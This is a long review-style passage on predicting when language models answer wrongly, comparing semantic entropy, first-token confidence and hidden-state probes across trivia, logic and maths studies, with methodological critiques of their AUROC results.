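Researchers often use semantic entropy as a baseline, but its scores vary widely between papers. Bhatnagar and colleagues report scores of 0.75 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports only 0.51 to 0.62 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-5.2, with ten samples each.

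The formula probably accounts for some of the difference. The review turns entropy into a confidence score of $1-H/\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of groups observed for that question. This gives a confidence of 0 both to an even split between two answers and to ten answers that all differ. The seven-two-one split gets 0.27, although it has more groups than the even split. Dividing by a different number for each question changes the ranking of questions, which is what the AUROC measures. Dividing by $\ln 10$ for every question would have preserved the ranking.

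### What the first token already shows

Sampling ten answers may also be an expensive way to estimate something the model has already computed, since the samples are draws from its next-token probabilities. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, read the probabilities directly. They take the 100 most probable candidates for the first token with real content, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and define first-token confidence as

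$$\varphi = 1-\frac{H}{\ln 100}.$$

If three candidates had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy would again be 0.80 and $\varphi$ would be 0.83.

They compared this score with how much ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7 agreed in meaning. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Semantic agreement, ten samples | First-token confidence |
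|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.705 | 0.839 | 0.875 |
| TriviaQA | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.764 |

First-token confidence scored higher than semantic agreement for all three models on both datasets, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons. Gabriel and Wang therefore say that it matches agreement rather than beats it. First-token confidence may have scored higher partly because it varies continuously, while agreement among ten samples can take only eleven values, so many questions tie.

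First-token confidence may not require generating an answer, although Gabriel and Wang describe it as needing one. The probabilities for the first token come from the hidden state at the last prompt token, so if the model begins with the answer itself, first-token confidence is a question-only predictor that needs no training. This fits the small gap that Kossen and colleagues found for short answers.

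The method should be much weaker when answers are full sentences. It skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", but if a response began "The capital of Australia is", it would use the probabilities for "The" rather than for the city's name. Gabriel and Wang tested only short factual answers and warn that the score will not reliably detect errors the model makes with high confidence.

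### Combining token and meaning signals

Adding semantic agreement to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average. The largest gain was 0.045, for Mistral-7B on trivia. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, so the samples mostly gave the same information as the first token.

Pawar and colleagues tried richer combinations of signals on harder material, including financial questions, long regulatory filings and photographs of handwritten cheques. Their simplest token score, TopK, combines the average uncertainty over tokens with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. "Stacked" classifiers learn from both token and meaning signals. CoCoA, an existing method, multiplies an answer's token uncertainty by how much its meaning differs from that of the other samples. These are averages of their published scores for GPT-5.4 over all seven datasets.

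| Method | Graded training answers needed? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semantic entropy | No | 0.55 |
| Graded semantic similarity (Von Neumann entropy) | No | 0.65 |
| CoCoA, sequence version | No | 0.68 |
| Stacked, best version | Yes | 0.68 |
| TopK | No | 0.69 |

For GPT-5.4, combining the signals did no better on average than token uncertainty alone. Across all four models, the stacked classifiers were best in nearly half of the cases, so the result depends on the model. The datasets had only 30 to 200 questions each, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. GPT-5.4's interface also returned just one candidate per token, so the token scores were based on less information than usual.

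All of these methods, including TopK, used ten or more sampled answers, so the study does not show how well token uncertainty from a single answer would have worked.

### Probes and sampling under one protocol

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the same answers and grades, using 17 datasets and four main models. The sampling methods used five extra answers at temperature 1. The probes were trained on graded data and by default used the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens. The table shows average AUROCs on the question-answering datasets.

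| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheck-NLI (do samples contradict the answer?) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities of one answer) | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA (probe trained on correctness) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

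For all four models, the token probabilities of a single answer predicted errors better than both sampling methods, and the probe trained on correctness did better still. Sampling did better on maths problems with Qwen3-14B, where an entropy score based on the probabilities of the sampled texts reached 0.825, against 0.772 for SAPLMA.

The semantic entropy probe clearly outscored semantic entropy for three of the four models, the opposite of what Kossen and colleagues found. A probe trained on many questions can average out some of the noise in entropy estimates from five samples, which may explain part of the difference, and weak sampling scores may explain the rest.

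Li and colleagues also used the test set to choose the direction of each detector's score. A detector with an AUROC of 0.4 would then appear as 0.6, which makes the weakest methods look better and can hide complete failures. None of the probes in the benchmark's default set-up use the question alone, so it compares ways of using the answer and doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by predicting before the model answers.

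### Cost in generated tokens

Li and colleagues measured how many tokens each detector needs beyond the original answer, using Llama-3.2-3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. A hundred examples are too few to train a probe well, so the table pairs these token counts with the AUROCs from the full question-answering tests.

| Detector | Extra tokens per question | Seconds per 100 questions | AUROC |
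|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 | 0.760 |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 10.9 | 0.630 |
| Self-evaluation, similar to P(True) | 68 | 173.9 | 0.685 |
| Lexical similarity of samples | 224 | 435.3 | 0.710 |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 443.8 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 224 | 452.9 | 0.658 |

The entropy probe needs its 224 tokens only during training, when it uses sampled answers to create its labels. The token counts are more reliable than the times. Li and colleagues list one other sampling method at 5.1 seconds, although it uses the same five answers as the rest, so it probably reused saved samples.

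Five samples totaled 224 tokens, or about 45 each. If the original answer was about as long, a late probe gives a score after about 45 tokens, and semantic entropy gives one after about 270 with five samples or 490 with ten. A question-only detector gives its score before the first token. For short factual answers, a trained probe or the token probabilities of one answer could match the accuracy of sampling several.

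## Control tests: a hard question or a wrong answer

Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, which is ten years too late. Of the questions the model got wrong, this was one of those that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probe rated most likely to be answered correctly. The question looks easy because Milne is famous, and the error is visible only in the answer.

A post-generation probe can miss such an error too. The hidden state it uses depends on both the question and the answer, so the probe may learn only to recognise hard questions. It would then score about as well as a question-only probe, and the small gap would not reveal that neither detects particular mistakes. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers to the same question, adding predictors one at a time, or testing a probe on a new task.

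### Two answers to the same question

In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, 100 questions of each kind with ten answers per question would give 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers, or 2.25 million pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Both answers belong to the same question in only 4,300 of these pairs, about 0.2%. A late probe that measures difficulty perfectly but uses nothing from the answers would have an AUROC of about 0.856, even though it would do no better than chance on those 4,300 pairs.

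The within-question AUROC compares only correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A predictor that uses only the question gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A predictor that reliably scores above 0.5 must be using something in the answer.

This test needs sampled answers, so it can't be used to check most of the gaps in the earlier sections, which were measured with greedy decoding. It also leaves out questions that the model gets wrong in every sample.

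### Choosing among thirty answers

Orgad and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question from TriviaQA, Winobias and Math. They scored every answer with their probe at the exact answer token and kept the highest-scoring one. They had trained the probe on one greedy answer per question, so its training data never included both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They compared the probe's choices with a random pick, the greedy answer and the most frequent answer. A question-only predictor would give all thirty answers the same score, so it could do no better than the random pick.

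With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's choices raised accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model usually got right. It reached 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model had no preference for the right answer:

- The model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, but the right answer at least once.
- The model gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often.
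- The model gave more than ten different answers.

(For the last group, the paper's label refers to questions on which the right answer never appeared. No selection method could help there, so the label is probably a slip for the neighbouring group, where it appeared at least once.)

The random pick is the fairest baseline. When one wrong answer makes up half the sample, the most frequent answer is wrong almost by definition and the greedy answer is usually wrong too, so almost any other way of choosing would look good by comparison.

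Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise such patterns on TriviaQA from the hidden states of the greedy answer. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers and 0.81 to 0.88 for questions that the model usually got right. It was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. These patterns are properties of the question, so the hidden state after an answer still holds a lot of information about the question. A late probe can use that information to detect that the model has no settled answer, but a settled wrong answer is much harder to detect.

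### Pairs from a looped model

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) measured the within-question AUROC directly. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is called looped because it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It answered synthetic logic questions, which give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question, so a question with two right and two wrong answers gives four right-wrong pairs.

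The probe's input was the average hidden state over the prompt and the first tokens of the response, and Kirin kept only responses that had not stated an answer by that point. The probe is therefore a mid-generation predictor. The table shows how often it gave the right response the higher score.

| Test | Pairs | Within-question AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, second set, held-out questions | 73 | 0.74 | 0.636–0.831 |
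| Logic, second set, all questions | 237 | 0.71 | 0.646–0.767 |
| Logic, first set | 209 | 0.68 | 0.602–0.755 |
| GSM8K | 253 | 0.53 | 0.450–0.613 |
| Logic, a second version of the model | 102 | 0.57 | 0.462–0.673 |

Kirin planned only the first and last of these tests in advance. The interval is wide because the 73 held-out pairs come from only 43 questions. The first model clearly scores above 0.5 on the logic task, but the results on GSM8K and for the second version are compatible with no effect or a modest one. Mixed results were rare on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time.

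A score above 0.5 does not show that the probe found a mistake in the logic. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong response reached its final answer sooner than the right one. The probe scored 0.76 on those pairs and 0.52 on the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving quickly towards a wrong answer, and that the probe can detect this from the early tokens. The signal is also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same tokens scored 0.76 on all 237 pairs, compared with the probe's 0.71.

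Kirin found a similar problem with finished answers. A probe chose one of four complete responses to each question. On 39 held-out questions with both right and wrong responses, it chose a right one 34 times, while random choice would average 23. But a selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the response had a final-answer line, chose a right one 35 times. Most of these questions had at least one unfinished or unreadable response, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly.

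Kirin then sampled until every question had four readable answers. On 32 mixed questions, choosing with the probe gave a correct answer 27 times and choosing with surface features 24 times, while random choice would average 20.7. The probe's lead was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Orgad and colleagues did not compare their probe with surface features, so some of their gains may also come from such features. This is less likely because they used the exact answer token, which an unfinished response often lacks.

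The source of the wrong answers also matters. Kirin trained other probes to rank candidate answers from public datasets, where many of the wrong answers were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones. The best probes picked a top candidate in about 63% of groups, against 28% by chance. In a small test with 16 questions, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of only 0.35 to 0.48 on answers the model wrote itself. A probe that detects planted errors may therefore be of little use for detecting a model's own mistakes.

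### Adding predictors one at a time

If answers are greedy or there are too few mixed questions, researchers can instead ask how much a predictor improves when it gets one more source of information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for hidden states. They combined everything else they had about a response into a baseline $S^*$, added the hidden state $H$ and measured the gain:

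$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^*+H)-\text{AUROC}(S^*).$$

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and must recall its identifier from a public catalogue. A response counts as an error if it contains an invented identifier. A real identifier for a different technique or weakness counts as correct, so the labels measure fabrication rather than accuracy. The second task is a multiple-choice exam called CyberMetric.

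Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of the baseline's five parts and another to combine the five scores. For the full version, they added a score from a logistic regression on the hidden state at the identifiers or at the answer letter. These are the AUROCs for Qwen.

| Information used | Identifiers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| The identifiers or the chosen letter | 0.9826 | 0.4884 |
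| Surface form, such as length and format | 0.6662 | 0.5329 |
| Text of the response or the chosen option | 0.9286 | 0.5304 |
| Token probabilities and agreement among samples | 0.8023 | 0.8256 |
| Text of the prompt | 0.6456 | 0.5783 |
| All five | 0.9889 | 0.8198 |
| Hidden state alone | 0.9438 | 0.8292 |
| All five and the hidden state | 0.9905 | 0.8487 |

The hidden state added far less on identifiers than on multiple choice, although it was the better predictor on identifiers when used alone. On identifiers, it added 0.0016 for Qwen (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0028) and 0.0040 for Llama (0.0014 to 0.0075). On multiple choice, it added 0.0289 for Qwen (0.0189 to 0.0389) and 0.0596 for Llama (0.0447 to 0.0751).

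The gains differ between the tasks partly because scores cannot exceed 1. Qwen's baseline on identifiers was so high that a predictor could add at most 0.011. The gains were about 14% of the distance from the baseline to 1 for both models on identifiers, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice.

The identifier baseline may also have memorized which identifiers were invented, because the same ones appeared in the training and test data. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on one block after training on the others. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.0285. They labelled the responses differently in this analysis, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. But the results suggest that hidden states help more when the test identifiers weren't in the training data.

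The gain from hidden states depends heavily on what the baseline contains. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and sample agreement from the baseline, Qwen's gain on multiple choice rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the predictor's final score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. Llama often explained its choice, and adding its full response to the baseline cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. A study with a weak baseline can therefore greatly overstate how useful hidden states are.

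### What this means for waiting

Li and colleagues read hidden states only at the answer, so their gains don't measure the value of waiting. On multiple choice, a classifier using only the prompt text scored 0.58, against 0.83 for the late hidden state, but that difference would greatly exaggerate what waiting adds. The prompt classifier relied on the frequencies of words and letter sequences, and a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question might have done much better.

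The strongest part of Qwen's multiple-choice baseline was also mostly available before Qwen answered. Qwen usually wrote only a letter, so the probabilities of the four options came from the state at the last prompt token. Those probabilities and sample agreement together scored 0.826, compared with 0.829 for the hidden state at the letter. This is further evidence that waiting helps little when the answer is a single letter.

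To measure the value of waiting with this method, a researcher would put the early probe in the baseline and then add the late one:

$$\Delta_{\text{wait}}=\text{AUROC}(\text{early}+\text{late})-\text{AUROC}(\text{early}).$$

With enough training data, this gap should be at least as large as the ordinary one, because the combined predictor can always use the late score alone. It will be larger when the late probe has lost some information about the question. Kirin's second logic test comes closest because its baseline included the state at the last prompt token. The first 48 tokens of reasoning added 0.049 to that baseline.

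A positive result would show that seeing the answer helps predict errors, but not why it helps. A hesitant or rambling answer may just make it easier to recognise that the question is hard. Only comparing answers to the same question rules out this explanation.

### A trivia probe on other questions

A probe that has only learned which topics a model is bad at should fail on a new set of questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with question-only probes on six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Each probe is a single direction in the hidden states, fitted as described earlier. They trained it on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other sets:

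- Notable people: the year in which a well-known person was born.
- Cities: the country in which a city lies.
- Medals: the country that won gold in a given Olympic event.
- Arithmetic: short sums, such as 5 plus 2.
- GSM8K: school maths problems that take several steps.

The main baselines were two classifiers trained on the same right-or-wrong grades, but using the question text instead of the model's hidden states. A separate OpenAI model converted the text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, which the classifiers took as input. One was a logistic regression and the other was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

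| Test questions | Trivia direction (range) | Logistic regression on text | XGBoost on text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
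| GSM8K | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the logistic regression was slightly better than the direction for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. XGBoost was better for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. The rivals had more flexible classifiers, but their success still shows that a predictor can do well on familiar trivia by recognising the kind of question. Late probes are open to the same doubt. At the exact answer, the probes of Orgad and colleagues scored 0.82 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, no better than XGBoost did from the question text. (XGBoost had almost five times as many training questions, and the models and prompts differed.)

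On the four sets other than GSM8K, the direction beat the logistic regression in 23 of 24 comparisons, the exception being Qwen on Medals. The direction did worse than stated confidence on arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B (0.835 against 0.913). The text classifiers sometimes did worse than chance, apparently because cues that a trivia question is easy can indicate that a sum is hard. Their lowest score was 0.337, for the 32-billion-parameter model on arithmetic.

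The hidden states therefore contain information about the model's chance of success that carries over to new topics. This is stronger evidence than a good score on trivia, but the prediction is still about the question. All answers were greedy, so the study can't show whether a late probe would have caught individual errors such as Milne's birth year.

### Why the trivia direction fails on GSM8K

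No method trained on trivia predicted success on GSM8K well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. But in their own results the trivia direction scored 0.83 on short sums, which is evidence against a simple split between facts and arithmetic. The number of steps is a more likely cause of the poor predictions on GSM8K, since a model can probably work out a short sum while it reads the question.

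The models solved 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems. Models of this kind usually solve more when they write out their reasoning, so the prompts probably led them to answer directly. The result may not hold when models write out their full reasoning.

The question-only state still has some use for GSM8K. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for the direction trained on trivia. (These figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, since otherwise always predicting failure would score at least 56%.) Training on more trivia questions did not help, so the trivia direction seems to be wrong for the task.

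Other pairs of datasets show the same thing. The directions trained on the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to each other, except those for cities and notable people. The direction trained on TriviaQA transferred best, probably because that dataset's questions are varied. Llama 3.3 70B had the most successful transfers between datasets, but it was the only model of its size in the study.

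A good ranking on a new task also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked city questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was 50% with the threshold chosen on trivia. Training the direction and setting the threshold on city questions gave 77%. Moving a probe to a new task will probably require some graded questions from that task to set the threshold.

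### Late probes on a new task

Reading the answer does not solve the transfer problem. Orgad and colleagues trained late probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which at first looks like evidence of a general signal for truth. But the probes rarely beat a score that needs no training: the lowest logit of any token in the exact answer. (A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability.)

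The set-up also favoured the probes. Orgad and colleagues chose the token and layer that worked best on the test task, and they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, so a probe that ranked answers backwards still scored above chance. In actual use, nobody would know to reverse the ranking.

Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) or common sense (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one. The question-only results were similar. The trivia direction worked on cities and birth years but not on GSM8K, and P(IK) did much worse on some tasks that it had not trained on. Kossen and colleagues found that training late probes on semantic entropy instead of correctness helps, but this changes the labels, not when the prediction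 is made.

### Does waiting help on a new task?

Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested an early and a late probe on the same new tasks. Singh came closer by training both kinds of probe on another language and testing them on Hinglish. The late probe did better in all six comparisons, but the task was the same as in training.

After a model answers, its token scores can be used to predict errors without graded examples, so nothing learned on one task has to work on another. The next table gives an indirect estimate of the benefit of waiting. It compares the lowest logit in the exact answer with a question-only probe trained on the task itself, using the AUROCs that Orgad and colleagues report for their four models.

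| Task | Lowest logit, no training | Question-only probe, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Math | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Winobias | 0.55 | 0.79 |

On trivia and maths, waiting for the answer improved error prediction about as much as thousands of graded questions did. On Winobias, waiting helped very little without training, perhaps because models are confident when they follow a stereotype.

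Waiting therefore looks well worth it for a new set of multi-step maths problems with no graded examples. The untrained late score reached 0.71 to 0.89 on Math, while the transferred trivia direction got at most 0.60 on GSM8K. The benefit is probably much smaller for new factual questions. Before the model had written anything, the trivia direction scored 0.75 on birth years and 0.84 on cities, close to the untrained late score on trivia. These comparisons mix different models, prompts and questions, so they indicate only where the benefit is likely to be large.

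## Maths and code: prediction before, during and after the solution

In several studies, predictions made early in a solution are almost as accurate as those made at its end. A predictor can estimate the chance of success without having the answer. Any benefit from waiting should be largest on problems that take several steps, because a model works out much of its answer as it writes.

### When the model works out the answer

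In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) interrupted two small Qwen2.5 models after each reasoning step and made them answer immediately. The table shows the share of 200 GSM8K problems they got right.

| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

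After one step, each model got only four problems right. With a full solution, the smaller model got 112 right and the larger one 98, so the first step yielded 3.5% and 4.1% of their eventual correct answers.

An interrupted model might fail to state a result it has already computed. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues avoided this problem in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) by looking for results in the model's hidden states. They used small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained linear probes to read the value of each variable at every token and layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for an answer that takes two or three steps was right 17% to 22% of the time before the model began its solution and 95% to 100% during it. Values that take one step could be read more often beforehand, 36% to 51% of the time.

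Even 17% probably overstates what the probes found. On one two-step puzzle, early accuracy was exactly 17.8% for five of the nine models tested, which may just be how often the most common digit was correct.

These models solved nearly all the puzzles, so a prediction of success made before the solution began would almost always have been right, even though the hidden states held no readable answer. Similarly, a question-only probe can do well on maths by recognising which problems the model can usually solve, without finding a partial result.

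### What each new token can add

For sampled solutions, the theory for finished answers extends to unfinished ones. Let $p_t$ be the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, given the question and the first $t$ tokens. The lowest possible Brier score at that point is $\mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)]$. On average $p_{t+1}$ equals $p_t$, so one more token lowers this floor by the mean squared change in the chance of success:

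$$\mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)]-\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})]=\mathbb{E}[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2].$$

Most tokens barely change that chance. Suppose a model is equally likely to set up a problem in either of two ways, one of which leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. The floor is 0.25 until the model chooses a set-up, and then drops to 0.16. An ideal predictor would therefore improve in jumps. The jumps come at different points in different solutions, so the average error over many solutions falls gradually.

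Researchers can estimate $p_t$ by having the model continue many times from the same point and measuring how often it gets the right answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses these success rates as one of the training targets for its probes. It defines an unfinished solution as recoverable if the model can still reach a correct answer from it. A solution that contains a mistake may still be recoverable, so detecting a mistake is not the same as predicting a wrong final answer.

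Under greedy decoding, a probe's score can rise only because the outcome becomes easier to read from the hidden state.

### From the question to the finished solution

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict from a language model's hidden state whether its solution would be right. They used greedy solutions from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of problems: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), cn-k12 (Chinese school exams) and Olympiad (competition maths). For each model and problem set, they trained the networks on 10,000 solutions and tested them on 1,000. Half the solutions were right, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the networks' accuracy at different points from the last prompt token to the end of the solution.

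| Model and problems | Question only | 10% | 50% | 90% | Finished | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | +9.4 |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | +1.8 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | −0.5 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | +15.5 |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 | +4.3 |
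| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | +4.1 |

Waiting for the finished solution improved prediction accuracy by 5.8 points on average. Afzal and colleagues found no real improvement for Llama on cn-k12 and Olympiad. But with 1,000 test solutions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test could have missed a gain of two or three points.

The largest gain was 15.5 points, for Mistral on AQuA, and 12.8 of those points came in the last tenth of the solution. Some of this gain was visible in the text, because when Mistral made a mistake, its result often matched none of the options, and it then wrote that the question might be wrong. BERT, an older language model that Afzal and colleagues trained to classify the text alone, improved from 60.1% to 71.8% on these solutions.

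The experiment probably understates the value of waiting. Afzal and colleagues chose the layer that worked best before the model answered and used it at every later point. They also read the last token generated so far instead of the token that states the answer. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, that choice removed most of the gap on maths between predicting before and after the answer.

The grading may have had the opposite effect for Mistral. People graded Llama's test solutions, while GPT-4o mini graded Mistral's, as it had graded the training data. A probe could therefore score higher on Mistral's solutions by learning which ones GPT-4o mini tends to accept, and this is easier when the probe has the whole solution. Waiting did help more for Mistral than for Llama on all three sets.

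### A flat curve does not mean an early answer

On Olympiad problems, the probe predicted Llama's success as well from the question as from the finished solution. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model may already have done part of the calculation. Llama's hidden states early in the solution were also more similar to its final ones on Olympiad and cn-k12 than on AQuA.

Their interruption test makes this explanation less likely. They stopped Llama partway through 100 solutions from each set and asked for a short answer. Halfway through the Olympiad solutions, the short answer matched the eventual one in only 28 of 100 cases. At 99% of the way through, it matched in only 57. The instruction to stop may have disrupted the model's output, but the test gives no evidence that Llama's answers were fixed before it began to write.

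Variation in difficulty is a more plausible explanation. The Olympiad set draws on international contests, forums, books and summer-school material, so some problems are much harder than others. A predictor can do well by recognising the hard ones. BERT reached 69.1% from the text of these questions alone, compared with 53.5% on AQuA.

### How much of the early score is difficulty

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The study tested Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 problems from MATH, half from the two easiest of five difficulty levels and half from the two hardest. Token uncertainty and length together scored at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

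Equal numbers of easy and hard problems don't remove the effect of difficulty. They make it easier to exploit, especially with the middle level left out. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would get an AUROC of

$$\frac{638\times509+\tfrac12(638\times112+241\times509)}{879\times621}\approx0.77.$$

The model got 638 easy problems right and 112 wrong, and 241 hard problems right and 509 wrong, so most of the advantage over guessing could come just from telling easy problems from hard ones.

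Within the easy half of the problems, David's probe scored 0.77 after four tokens and 0.84 after 32. Within the hard half, it scored 0.72 and 0.76. So some early signal remains without the difference in difficulty between the halves, and waiting for 28 more tokens helps. Each half still mixes two difficulty levels, so difficulty may also explain part of these scores.

David did not test a probe before the first token, so the study doesn't show that even four tokens are needed for the prediction. Lugoloobi and colleagues' question-only probes also reached 0.84 on maths with one of their models. The first four tokens of a solution rarely contain any mathematics, so David's probe probably still relied mainly on the question.

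The scores later in the solution come from fewer solutions. All 1,500 reached four tokens, but only 566 reached 512. The solutions that ended earlier were mostly to easier problems, so the remaining problems differed less in difficulty, which left the probe less to use. David points out that scores can therefore fall because the sample has changed, even if the signal has not weakened. Afzal and colleagues avoid this by measuring progress as a percentage of each solution, so every solution is included at every point.

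*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar claim for the first reasoning step. A probe on that step alone had an AUROC of 0.787, which the paper describes as 98% of the score for the full solution. That ratio understates the loss, because guessing already scores 0.5. Averaging the probe's scores over all steps gave a higher AUROC of 0.827, and the first step alone provides about 88% of that average's improvement over guessing. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the first step scored only 0.686.

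The same paper suggests that the timing depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions were furthest apart at the first step. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution progressed. Garcia's results make it unlikely that the smaller model had found its answers after one step, at least on GSM8K. Its early signal therefore probably reflects something else, such as a poor choice of method or a hard problem.

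### Answers that appear before the end

A predictor used partway through generation may appear to forecast success when the text already contains an answer. This is a particular problem with reasoning models, which often reach an answer, check it and try again.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split such solutions into segments at words like "wait" and "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the intermediate answer at the end of each segment. They then trained probes to predict, from earlier points in a segment, whether its answer would be right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the segment, 69% halfway, 74% at the 95% mark and 79% at its peak. It rose steeply in the first tenth, then changed little until the last tenth.

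The final rise fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is strongest at the exact answer. The early rise is harder to interpret because, from the second segment on, the text already contains at least one answer, and a model that double-checks its work will often reach the same answer again. The probe's score at the start of a new segment may therefore reflect an earlier answer. Zhang and colleagues did not report a question-only score or separate scores for first segments, either of which would help test this.

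Kirin found this problem in earlier versions of his experiment, which used the looped model's solution up to the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER". Of the 1,557 solutions to logic questions he examined, 56% contained the correct conclusion before that line. On GSM8K, he had ended the text just before the first appearance of the correct number to hide the answer. But this made the length of the text depend on whether the model had found that number, which revealed part of the label.

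For a cleaner test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of new logic solutions and removed solutions that already included an answer in those tokens. That left 412 test solutions, of which 45 were wrong. The table compares the hidden-state probe with predictors that don't use hidden states.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Word and letter frequencies in the prompt and first 48 tokens | 0.641 |
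| Proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text | 0.770 |

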